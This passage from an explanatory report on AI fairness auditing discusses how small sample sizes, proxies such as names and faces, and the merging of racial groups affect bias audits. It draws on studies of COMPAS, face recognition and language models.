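| 97 of 323 people | 25% to 35% | 25% to 35% |

The two methods give similar intervals for large groups. For small groups, the Wilson interval is more reliable, but it is still very wide because the sample has so few people.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) examine the gap between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. They use the standard formula only if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside the group and outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally likely and updates this with the data. It then draws many plausible pairs of rates and reports the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the gaps.

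They also calculate when a group is too small to show a disadvantage. If a system rejects 30 per cent of people overall, an auditor needs at least six rejections in a group of ten for significant evidence of a disadvantage. If the system rejects half of all people, the auditor needs nine. If it rejects 90 per cent, as a screening tool for a popular job might, the auditor needs a group of at least 35, even if everyone in it was rejected.

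A group too small to meet these limits has not passed the audit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a 15-point gap in test data, and its method detected the gap in about 9 per cent of runs when the group had five people and about 95 per cent when it had 120. The paper recommends calling such small groups "unresolved" and reporting their raw figures, their size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. This lets auditors include small groups without overstating what the data show.

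Some auditors instead set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports selection rates only for groups with at least 100 records, and error rates only if a group also has at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. Even so, one of its comparisons, on hospital readmissions, relies on 43 cases from one racial group and 31 from another, and those 31 come from only 24 patients. In the same paper, rerunning the models with different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error already made uncertain, and none of the 43 clearer ones.

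The better solution is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of small groups than a random sample would contain. An auditor who recruits 323 people from each of the five groups in the first table needs only 1,615 in total, and can still estimate an overall error rate by weighting each group by its population share. Rutherford and colleagues did something similar with data they already had. Black and Asian people each made up about 1 per cent of their British data, but the researchers put most of them in the test set, where each group made up 19 per cent.

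Auditors can also pool data. Combining several years of records does little harm if the system has not changed. Merging groups is riskier because differences between them disappear into an average. Rutherford and colleagues combined Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people in Britain into one Asian group, and acknowledge that it differs a lot from the Asian group in their American data, which is probably more East Asian. A compromise is a statistical model that estimates each group separately but pulls the estimates for small groups towards those for related ones. This reduces random error, though it can make a real difference look smaller.

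### The COMPAS data

Courts in several US states use a program called COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained scores from Florida for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants later reoffended.

*Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* reanalysed these data. At a true error rate of 30 per cent, the simple formula gives margins of ±16 points for the 32 Asian defendants and ±21 for the 18 Native Americans. The margin for Native Americans is therefore wider than the reanalysis's 20-point threshold for unfairness. The dispute over COMPAS is largely about false positives, people whom the program rated as risky but who did not reoffend. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so if half of the 18 Native Americans reoffended, only nine would remain and the margin would grow to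 ±30 points. But for Black defendants, the reanalysis found a 22-point gap in false positive rates compared with everyone else, which is far too large to be chance in a dataset of this size.

The researchers were right not to base conclusions on 18 people, but wrong to blame the small numbers for the low accuracy. A small sample makes a measured rate less certain without pushing it down, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower. A shortage of Native Americans in the data the developer used to build COMPAS, however, could reduce accuracy. That would be a flaw in the program and a reason to investigate further.

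An auditor would need records on about 129,000 defendants to reach 323 Native Americans at the rate in this dataset (18 in 7,214). It would be easier to look for records from places where more Native Americans live. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests that audits of groups this small also examine how the system reaches its decisions and what information it uses. COMPAS relies on a questionnaire with topics from family history to personal ideology, and even without statistics on outcomes, an auditor can ask whether a question puts Native Americans at a disadvantage.

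### Paired-prompt tests

The argument from small samples mostly does not apply to paired-prompt tests, because the auditor writes the cases. Running 323 prompts about Pacific Islanders costs the same as running 323 about White people.

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, for example, researchers had five models write emails telling job applicants whether they had been successful. Three of the models wrote 756,000 emails each, split equally among six combinations of race and gender (126,000 per combination), although White people outnumber Black people in the US by about five to one.

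The audit needed large samples because the difference between the most and least favoured groups was only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A margin of ±5 points would be too wide to detect gaps of that size. To get a margin of ±1 point at an error rate of 30 per cent, an auditor needs about 8,070 cases per group. An auditor can afford to run that many prompts, but a random sample of people would have to include more than 700,000 to contain 8,070 American Indians.

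The number of names is a separate limit. Running more prompts measures more precisely how a model treats the names tested, but reveals little about how it treats other names from the same group. With only ten names for a group, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a result reflects the group or those particular names, however many prompts they run.

### Names as a proxy

The main obstacle in a paired-prompt test is the proxy, the signal used in place of a person's own statement of race. The hiring audit left out Asian people because fewer than 15 Asian first names met its criteria. It did test Hispanic names, and Hispanic men's names had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models. An audit of only White, Black and Asian names would have missed this result.

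The shortage of Asian names is partly due to the source and to the use of first names alone. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports that the names came from voter files in Southern states. It also finds that Asian surnames in Florida tend to be both common and distinctive, with exceptions such as Lee. Black surnames are less distinctive because many White people have them too. Surnames are therefore the easier way to signal that a candidate is Asian, and first names the easier way to signal that a candidate is Black. Using full names would help with both.

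Better data are now available. In April 2026 the Census Bureau published first names by race and Hispanic origin, along with surnames. It had not released data on first names since the 1990 census (U.S. Census Bureau, *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The new tables cover all 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames that occurred at least 100 times (U.S. Census Bureau, *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). An auditor who finds too few names in the older source can try again with these.

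### Groups without official name tables

Chasalow and colleagues designed ℓBISG for groups that official name tables don't cover. It builds on an established method, BISG, which uses a person's surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. BISG needs a table showing how common each surname is in each group, but the Census Bureau publishes these tables only for a few broad categories. BISG therefore cannot separate Chinese from Korean Americans, for example.

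ℓBISG replaces the table with a list of typical surnames for each group. The list can come from existing records or from a language model. The method then takes four steps:

1. An embedding model turns every surname into numbers, and a second model learns to score how closely each surname resembles those on each list.
2. The method sorts surnames with similar scores into clusters.
3. It compares where the surnames in each cluster are common with where each group lives, and from this estimates how common the cluster is within each group.
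4. It combines that estimate with the make-up of a person's neighbourhood to give the probability that the person belongs to each group.

For some groups, the official figures do not show where members live either. The researchers estimate this from the surname lists, assuming that nobody outside a group has a surname on its list. They tested this version on the 1900 census, which recorded Chinese and Japanese people separately. They scored how well the method ranked members of a group above everyone else, with 1 as a perfect score. ℓBISG scored 0.52 for Chinese people and 0.72 for Japanese people, almost the same as when the researchers gave it the true number of each in every county. Location alone scored 0.12 and 0.37.

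The results are weaker where names are poor signals of race. In Florida, only 17 per cent of voters with a surname on the language model's Asian list were Asian, compared with 64 per cent for a list based on census data. In 1900, almost no one with a surname on the American Indian list was American Indian, and nearly all were White or Black. In the tests on present-day voters, the researchers put American Indians and Alaska Natives into "other".

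ℓBISG can tolerate a poor list because it also uses location. A model reading a résumé in a paired-prompt test may see only the name, so an auditor who took surnames straight from such a list would mostly be testing names that White people have. The method is better suited to records of real people whose race is missing, though New York's rules forbid this kind of guessing in compliance audits.

Even with real records, auditors should keep the probabilities rather than assign each person to the most likely group. Chasalow and colleagues show that such assignments shrink the measured disparity. Suppose the true gap between a group and everyone else is 10 points. If 20 per cent of the people assigned to the group don't belong to it, and 10 per cent of those assigned elsewhere do, the measured gap is 10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1), or 7 points. This calculation assumes that a person's name has no effect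 on the outcome once race and location are known. That may be true of voting, but a résumé screener can respond to the name itself.

### Photographs as a proxy

Auditors of face recognition and image generators usually rely on someone's judgement of what race a face appears to be. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested how consistent these judgements are. They trained a classifier on each of four collections of face photographs that all use the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian, so that each classifier learned its collection's way of labelling. They then had all four classify the same faces and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

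Average agreement was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The largest group in the US census was therefore the hardest to label consistently. Khan and Fu also collected photographs of two ethnic groups from each region and found large differences within the categories:

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian 0.89 | Ethiopian 0.58 |
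| Europe | Icelandic 0.94 | Sardinian 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean 0.96 | Filipino 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali 0.70 | Balochi 0.35 |

They conclude that the collections partly encode stereotypes, so that only people who look typical of a category get consistent labels. With only 27 to 49 photographs per ethnic group, the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is the same in all four regions. A second experiment supports their conclusion. Classifiers trained on different thirds of one collection generally agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different collections, even though the thirds contained far fewer faces. The collections therefore seem to follow different rules for assigning race.

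Khan and Fu point out that the four categories have no place for Indigenous Americans. FairFace, one of the four collections, originally had a category for them. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, started from the Census Bureau's categories, treated Latino as a race, and separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces. They discarded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they had found "very few examples", yet they call leaving Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern people out of face datasets "a strong form of discrimination".

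The way Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced the collection may have made the shortage worse. They estimated the racial make-up of the photographs from each country, then took more from countries with fewer White faces. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe. This helped them find other groups, but it also ended collection from the country where most Native Hawaiians live. Three crowd workers labelled each face. If they could not agree, three others tried, and the researchers discarded the face if the second group could not agree either, so the collection under-represents ambiguous faces.

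Later audits inherit these choices. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how AI models associate faces with healthcare jobs, uses FairFace because it is balanced and has detailed racial categories. The audit therefore covers Middle Eastern people, whom most US audits leave out, but it cannot show how the models treat Native Americans.

Image generators are also difficult to audit by race because the people in the pictures don't exist and have no race to report. For *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), Mucher, Pham and colleagues gave three generators 150 prompts that mentioned a job, a place or a surname, and made 100 images for each. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the faces into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other, then compared the results with census figures. Native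 Americans and Pacific Islanders were counted as "Other".

To check the classifier, two of the researchers labelled 300 of the images themselves. On a scale similar to Khan and Fu's, their agreement was 0.79 with each other and averaged 0.72 with Gemini. For Hispanic faces, agreement was only 0.46. Most disagreements were over whether a face was Hispanic or White, and Gemini chose Hispanic more often than the researchers did. The finding that Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced too many Hispanic faces for prompts about places could therefore be partly due to classifier error. The finding that Stable Diffusion produced too few is more secure, because this error would raise the count of Hispanic faces.

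Measurement is probably the best argument for testing only White, Black and Asian people. Mucher and colleagues cite earlier research showing that general-purpose classifiers are most reliable for those three groups, and note that Hispanic people can have any appearance. They kept the Hispanic category anyway because the Latino population is large. But the argument applies only to audits that judge race by appearance. Khan and Fu's results for Ethiopians and Filipinos also show that, even within the three groups, classifiers are reliable mainly for people whose looks fit the classifier's pattern for their group.

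### Stating the group in words

An auditor can avoid proxies by writing the group into the prompt, as Fagan and colleagues did. The phrase "a Native Hawaiian applicant" requires no photograph or table of names, so an auditor can include groups that drop out of name-based audits with no extra work. The auditor can also test Arab, Filipino or Dalit candidates without deciding which official category they belong to.

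A test that states a person's race measures how a model responds to the label, not what it infers from a name or whether it acts on that inference. Résumés rarely state the applicant's race. If a developer has trained a model to be careful whenever a prompt mentions race, the model could also pass a test with labels and still treat names unequally. Labels are more realistic for hospital notes, which often record a patient's race, and for chatbots whose users describe themselves.

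Labels can also bring out stereotypes that weaker signals would not. Mucher and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study of image generators, prompts naming an ethnicity produced less varied skin tones than prompts naming any other stigmatized identity tested. Language models may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to treat a label as a neutral substitute for a name.

For a group with no distinctive names, an auditor could use details that appear on real résumés, such as a degree from a tribal college or membership of a Pacific Islander student association. The other candidate in each pair would need a comparable college or association; otherwise, the model might be responding to the college's quality instead of the applicant's race.

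## What audits miss when groups are dropped or merged

Leaving a group out of an audit hides a gap only if the system treats that group differently from the groups the auditor tested. Some researchers have tested systems on American Indians, Pacific Islanders, Arab people or narrower Asian groups, and several found their largest gap in a group that an audit of White, Black and Asian people would have skipped. Others found almost no gap.

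### American Indians in face recognition

Probably the most serious case comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that tests face recognition software. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections, but only the police mugshots were labeled with each person's race.

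A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and treats them as showing the same person if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive occurs when the score for photographs of two different people reaches that threshold. Operators nearly always use one threshold for everybody, so if an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, that group gets more false positives.

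In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Rates were also elevated for Black and Asian people, and the order depended on sex and on the algorithm. An auditor who tested only White, Black and Asian faces would have found a disparity but understated it and missed the people most at risk. American Indian and Asian people also had more false negatives, where the algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person. Grother and colleagues caution that the difference in false negatives may come from longer gaps between the photographs.

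False positives are the bigger problem. Across the demographic groups in the study, false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. A false match in a criminal investigation can also lead to a false accusation.

However, the mugshot result is for one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person. Police more often search for one face in a database. In its news release about the study, NIST singled out Black women as having higher false positive rates in those searches. It also noted that some algorithms did not have this problem, and that the most equitable ones were among the most accurate.

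In its later results, NIST no longer sorts people by US racial category, so those results don't show whether the gap for American Indians has closed. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, NIST now compares database search results for men and women born in four regions: Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. It uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and picks countries with little recent migration between continents, which rules out the United States. The one-to-one results in *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, also use regions of birth.

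Some algorithms still show large gaps in the later results. In one example from NIST, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the first gap comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to match a lookalike. But this 3.4-fold difference in numbers is far too small to explain a 200-fold gap.

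### Native Hawaiians in debates and CVs

Language models can also treat the smallest groups most differently, though not always worse. In *With a Grain of SALT*, Arif, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested four fairly small Llama and Gemma models on six racial groups. In one task, a model wrote a debate between members of two groups on a question with no clear right answer, such as whether remote work is better than office work. The model then picked the winner. They used 25 topics and ran each debate again with the groups in the opposite order.

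Their bias score is:

score = (wins − losses) / total comparisons

A score of 0 means the two groups won equally often, and a positive score means the model favoured the first group. The table shows each group's scores against White people. The middle column assumes that all 50 debates had a winner. The last column is for a separate task in which the models wrote CVs for members of each group.

| Group | Debate score, Llama 3.2 11B | Debates won and lost | CV scores, all four models |
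|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian | 0.96 | 49–1 | −0.32 to −0.20 |
| American Indian | 0.88 | 47–3 | −0.24 to 0.12 |
| African-American | 0.68 | 42–8 | 0.20 to 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 0.64 | 41–9 | −0.20 to 0.36 |
| Asian | 0.44 | 36–14 | −0.24 to 0.24 |

The debate scores show a bias against White people, and the two largest scores are for groups that an audit of only White, Black and Asian people would have omitted. Such an audit would still have found the bias, but would have put the largest gap at 0.68 instead of 0.96.

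The exact order is not very reliable, because the difference between 0.96 and 0.88 is two debates. Either Native Hawaiians or American Indians had the largest gap, or tied for it, in all four models, but in the smaller Llama model Native Hawaiians had the smallest gap of the five groups.

The CV results are arguably more important. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, removed signs of identity from the CVs and chose the better one in each pair. In all four models' output, it preferred African-American candidates' CVs to White candidates', and White candidates' CVs to Native Hawaiians'. Native Hawaiians were the only group whose CVs did worse than White candidates' in all four. An auditor who tested only White, Black and Asian people would have seen no sign of this, because neither Black nor Asian candidates did consistently worse than White ones.

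Each CV score is based on only 25 professions, so any one of the four could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all four point in the same direction. The models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's leading models would behave.

### Characters who are missing or need help

A model can also disadvantage a group by leaving its members out. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) had five models from 2023 write 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers estimated each character's race from their first name, using the share of people with that name who belong to each group. A character called Maria, for example, counted as 72.3 per cent Hispanic.

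They calculated two ratios:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the US population

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

The first ratio comes from stories in which neither character had power over the other. A ratio of 1 means the group appears as often in the stories as in the population, and 0.5 means half as often. The second ratio comes from prompts with an unequal pair, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. If a group made up 6 per cent of the struggling students and 2 per cent of the star students, its subordination ratio would be 3.

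White characters were overrepresented relative to their share of the population, with median ratios between about 1.25 and 1.34 depending on the setting. The medians for all other racial groups fell between 0.22 and 0.66. The lowest, 0.22, was for Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) characters in stories about work.

The highest of those medians, 0.66, was for Pacific Islanders in stories about work, but it probably makes the models look better than they were. The models used almost no names with more than a 24 per cent chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander. The ratio therefore comes mostly from small fractions of names that usually belong to people from other groups, and few readers would recognize a character with such a name as a Pacific Islander. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the models used almost no names with more than a 10 per cent chance of belonging to someone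 in that group.

This may be partly because few American Indians have distinctive first names. But Shieh and colleagues also searched the stories for phrases such as "Native American" and for the names of Native nations and Pacific islands. These were rare, and most of the nations never appeared. The researchers found too few recognizable characters to calculate subordination ratios for distinctive names from either group.

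They could for the other groups. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the school stories with unequal pairs.

| Name | Group most associated with it | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling / star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | White | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Jamal | Black | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Hiroshi | Asian | 0 | 36 | – |
| Maria | Hispanic | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | Hispanic | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
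| Ahmed | MENA | 0 | 134 | – |

An audit of only White, Black and Asian characters would have found the general pattern but missed how the stories treated Maria and Ahmed. Maria was a struggling student more than twice as often as Sarah, the most common name for White women in the study. Ahmed was never the star student. In one GPT-4 story, he is an irritable foreign student from Cairo who gets help with engineering and English from an American classmate.

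Shieh and colleagues report some very large ratios, such as 1,308.6 for Hispanic men as students in stories by Claude 2.0. Ratios of that size come from dividing by a number close to zero, so their direction is much more reliable than their exact value. The MENA and Pacific Islander estimates are rougher than the rest because the voter records behind most of the name data have no separate category for either group. For these groups, the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia from the relevant countries.

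### Arab names

A more recent comparison of names also found a distinct result for a group that the 1997 federal standard counts as White. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* reports an experiment, run between January and March 2026, in which 19 models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the people in short biographies, such as whether the person was intelligent, warm or worth hiring. The experiment compared each minority group's names with White names.

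It produced 116 statistically significant differences after correction for the large number of tests. Arab names accounted for 37 of them, more than Asian (31), Black (30) or Hispanic names (18). An audit of only White, Black and Asian names would have found slightly more than half of the differences (61).

All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The gap for Black names was 3.1 points. The models also tended to rate people with Arab names higher on thinking ability, but 17 models rated them as worse communicators and 16 rated them as less warm, both by an average of 2.4 points. The results for Asian names were similar, with 17 models giving higher ratings for intelligence and 18 giving lower ratings for sociability.

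An auditor who used White names to represent Arab people would have missed all of this. The direction of the hiring gap may also surprise auditors who look only for discrimination against minorities.

Most of the differences were small, and the great majority of the 2,964 tests showed no significant difference. An Arab name can also suggest that someone is Muslim or an immigrant, so the experiment can't show whether the models were responding to ethnicity, religion or immigration status.

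### How merging groups hides a gap

An auditor can include everyone and still miss a disparity by putting two differently treated groups into one category. Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,600 applicants. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Subgroup A | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Subgroup B | 300 | 90 | 30% |
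| A and B merged | 600 | 240 | 40% |

If the auditor merges A and B, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the auditor tests them separately, subgroup A has the highest rate and subgroup B's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.60, well below the four-fifths threshold. The merged rate is an average weighted by size:

merged rate = (applicants in A × rate for A + applicants in B × rate for B) / (applicants in A + applicants in B)

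A small subgroup can fare much worse than the rest of its category without changing the average much. If subgroup A had 500 applicants and a rate of 42 per cent, and subgroup B had 100 applicants and a rate of 30 per cent, the merged rate would still be 40 per cent.

In the school stories, no star student is named Ahmed. An auditor who followed the 1997 federal categories, counted Ahmed as White and added his appearances to John's could not see this in the combined figures. The two names together would have 5,239 star students and 3,139 struggling ones, and the ratio of struggling to star students would be 0.60, compared with 0.57 for John alone.

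Some audits still report a single "Asian or Pacific Islander" result, which can also hide gaps by averaging the two groups together. In all four models that Arif and colleagues tested, Native Hawaiians beat Asian people in most debates, by scores of 0.44 to 0.56. In CV writing, Asian candidates won instead, by 0.28 to 0.56.

The category "Black" can also hide large differences in error rates, because a US audit would normally put Somali, Nigerian and Haitian Americans into one group. In the one-to-one tests by Grother and colleagues, almost every algorithm had its highest false positive rate when comparing Somali faces with each other. Compared with the rates for Eastern Europeans, those for East Africans were often about 100 times as high, and those for West Africans were 10 to 100 times as high. The researchers suspected a labelling error or a small sample but ruled out both. The result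 for Somali men used about 1.7 million comparisons of photographs of 1,974 people.

Models can also treat members of the same racial group differently depending on how they write. The same 19 models that rated Black names as more hireable also compared texts in standard English with versions in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 rated the writers of the dialect versions as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average. An auditor who signalled race only through names would conclude that the models favour Black applicants and would miss the penalty for a dialect that some of those applicants use.

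### Asian subgroups and health advice

Health research has some of the clearest evidence that broad racial categories hide differences, because it often reports smaller groups. *Disaggregated Health Data in LLMs* (Balasuriya Mudiyanselage, Jayprakash and colleagues, 2025) cites type 2 diabetes rates of 12.6 per cent among Indian and Pakistani Americans, 4.3 per cent among Chinese Americans and 7.6 per cent among non-Hispanic White people. A population split equally between the Indian and Pakistani group and the Chinese group would average about 8.5 per cent, close to the White rate, although the first group's rate is much higher and the second's much lower.

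They also cite *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva et al., 2023), which examined this problem in the scores hospitals use to predict patient outcomes. The study found that broad race groups in US healthcare data can mask important disparities among more specific groups. A score could therefore seem to work well for Asian patients overall while giving poor predictions for some of them.

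Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 which health issues a member of a given group should be concerned about. They asked about 21 Asian American subgroups from a Census Bureau list and about "Asian American" in general, and collected 1,000 answers for each between August and October 2024. They ranked the conditions by how often the model mentioned them and compared each subgroup's ranking with the general one.

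Their measure, Kendall's tau, takes every possible pair of conditions and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Some of the results were:

| Subgroup | Tau against "Asian American" | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.77 | 11% |
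| Taiwanese | 0.77 | 11% |
| Japanese | 0.74 | 13% |
| Korean | 0.64 | 18% |
| Filipino | 0.44 | 28% |
| Hmong | 0.38 | 31% |
| Sri Lankan | 0.30 | 34% |
| Indian | 0.22 | 39% |

GPT-3.5's advice to "Asian Americans" was mostly the advice it would give to East Asians. An auditor who tested only that label would learn little about the advice for Indian Americans, whose ranking was the least similar of all 21.

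The groups have different health risks, so these differences are not errors in themselves. GPT-3.5 got some of them right, such as the greater importance of trauma for Cambodian and Hmong Americans, many of whose families came as refugees. But on average 63 per cent of the conditions it listed for a subgroup also appeared on the general list, and it left out some serious risks.

One was cervical cancer among Hmong women. In California their rate was 36.6 per 100,000, compared with 11.8 for Asian and Pacific Islander women as a whole and 8.0 for non-Hispanic White women. The merged figure is less than a third of the Hmong rate, so a model that learned mainly from merged figures would be unlikely to mention the risk. The test was somewhat harsh here, since the prompt did not say that the person was a woman. The researchers also tested only GPT-3.5, which is an old model.

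### People of more than one race

Multiracial people are easy to drop and easy to merge. Most audits don't mention them, though New York's compliance audits do.

An auditor who has data on multiracial people must decide which group to count them in, and the choice can change the result. In another invented example, a system makes errors for 100 of 1,000 people who are only White (10 per cent), 40 of 200 people who are only Black (20 per cent) and 14 of 100 people who are both (14 per cent).

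| How the auditor counts people who are both | White error rate | Black error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| Counts them as White | 10.4% | 20.0% | 9.6 points |
| Counts them as Black | 10.0% | 18.0% | 8.0 points |
| Counts them in both groups | 10.4% | 18.0% | 7.6 points |

The system is the same in every row. An auditor who wanted to report a small gap could count multiracial people in both groups, and a reader who didn't know the rule couldn't tell. Few of the papers that Abdu and colleagues reviewed disclosed their rule.

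A separate category avoids this problem but combines people who are Black and White with people who are Asian and White, and a system may treat them very differently. Under the 2020 census coding, it would also include millions of Hispanic people. If there are enough people, the auditor can report the most common combinations separately. Otherwise, the auditor can calculate the gap under two or three rules and see whether the conclusion changes.

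Paired-prompt tests have a different problem, which is that hardly any name signals that someone is multiracial. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to include a multiracial group in such a test. It used Census Bureau surname data, which include the share of people with each surname who report two or more races. That share is small for most surnames, so a model would usually have associated the sender of the email with another group. An auditor could get a clearer signal by having the sender mention, for instance, a Black mother and a Korean father.

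### Audits that find little or nothing

Wang and colleagues also provide one of the best examples of an audit that tested more groups and found almost no differences. They had six models answer emails to a university librarian about a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name or a city's past population. The senders' names represented six groups: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, Hispanic, and two or more races. Five models wrote 2,500 replies each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,976.

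The researchers then trained three kinds of software to guess the sender's group from the wording of the reply. If a model wrote differently to different groups, the guesses should be right more often than chance, which is 16.7 per cent for six equal groups. Only one of the 18 combinations of model and software in the main analysis did significantly better than chance. It guessed correctly for 18.6 per cent of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B, and no single word explained the result.

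This is good evidence that the models did not change their wording much in response to these names. It is weaker evidence that they would treat people from the six groups equally, because the names were often poor signals of race. The researchers chose first names without regard to race and assigned surnames in proportion to census shares, so an email from "John Wang" could occasionally count as coming from a White or Black person. These mismatches shrink any difference between the groups. Questions about a city's population also leave little room for stereotypes to affect the answers.

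Other studies found little or no difference in some comparisons. Arif and colleagues found large gaps for Native Hawaiians in debates but almost none in career advice, where scores comparing them with White people ranged from −0.04 to 0.12. Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives for some database-search algorithms. Arif and colleagues calculated 300 racial scores, covering 15 pairs of groups on five tasks in four models. That is enough to produce some false alarms, so an isolated extreme score is weaker evidence than one that recurs across models.

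When an audit doesn't test a group, it leaves open whether the system mistreats that group. The answer has varied with the group, the task and the model.

Even an audit of six groups can omit an important one. Wang and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which human librarians gave less complete and less courteous replies to emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. Their audit covered Black senders but had no separate group for Arab senders, so it can't show whether the models avoid the librarians' bias against Arab-sounding names.

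## Other ways of choosing groups

Auditors who stop using census shares still have to decide which groups to test. Suppose an employer in Alaska uses an AI tool that scores applicants on the text of their résumés. An auditor who tested only White, Black and Asian applicants would leave out Alaska Natives, who belong to the state's second-largest racial group.

### Social salience

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a criterion that doesn't depend on a group's size. He defines a group as socially salient if being seen as a member of it affects how people treat one another in many settings. Race and sex qualify in most countries. Eye colour doesn't, because even if one manager refused to hire people with green eyes, landlords, teachers and police officers would pay no attention to eye colour.

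Salience is a good reason to test a group because the harm from bias against it accumulates. An applicant whom one employer rejects for having green eyes can expect fair treatment from the next, while an Alaska Native applicant may face the same bias from other employers, landlords and lenders. The definition also concerns perceived membership, which makes it suitable for testing a résumé screener.

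In Alaska, an auditor following this rule would almost certainly compare Alaska Native applicants with White applicants, and probably test Black and Hispanic applicants too. It is less clear whether Filipino applicants should have their own group. Mickel notes that some Filipinos identify culturally as Latino, that schools tend to treat them as Asian, and that researchers have classified them both ways.

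The definition doesn't settle who judges which groups are salient. According to Mickel, AI researchers often assume that everyone agrees on the salient categories in their society. An auditor could look for evidence instead, such as discrimination complaints or field experiments with employers, but a small group that nobody has studied would seem to face no discrimination. Salience also describes how people treat each other, and a model may have learned different patterns. If the screener marked down everyone with a history of seasonal work, an auditor who tested only salient groups could miss that penalty.

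### Context of use

Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that auditors should choose groups to suit the application and give a reason for each choice. Wang objects to tests that treat race, gender, age and disability as the same variable. One widely used test of language models applied 16 documented stereotypes, including that women don't belong in science and technology, to every group. It therefore counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, though the real stereotype is closer to the opposite.

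Wang suggests starting with the law that covers the application and the history of who has faced discrimination there. The paper works through the example of a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra:

- Gender: the chatbot should treat students the same.
- Race: some differences may be justified, because word problems that fit students' language and culture can help them learn.
- Age: the chatbot should be suitable for teenagers without talking down to adults.
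- Learning ability: this is probably the most relevant characteristic, although few bias audits consider it.
- Sexual orientation and marital status: an auditor might decide that these are not especially relevant.

For the résumé screener, an auditor would choose race, sex and age (divided at 40) based on US employment law, and Alaska Natives based on local history. The auditor would then look at what the screener reads, and might check how it scores village addresses or jobs with tribal organisations.

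Choosing groups by context addresses the common worry that auditors who look beyond a few groups will have to test endless combinations. Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" for the way forms of discrimination interact, and Wang points out that comparing only Black and White men and women was enough to make her point.

However, law and history mostly show discrimination that people already know about, and an AI system can be biased in new ways. Few people would have predicted from the history of hiring that 19 language models would all rate Arab names as more hireable than White ones. A company could also use context as an excuse to leave out a group that its system treats badly.

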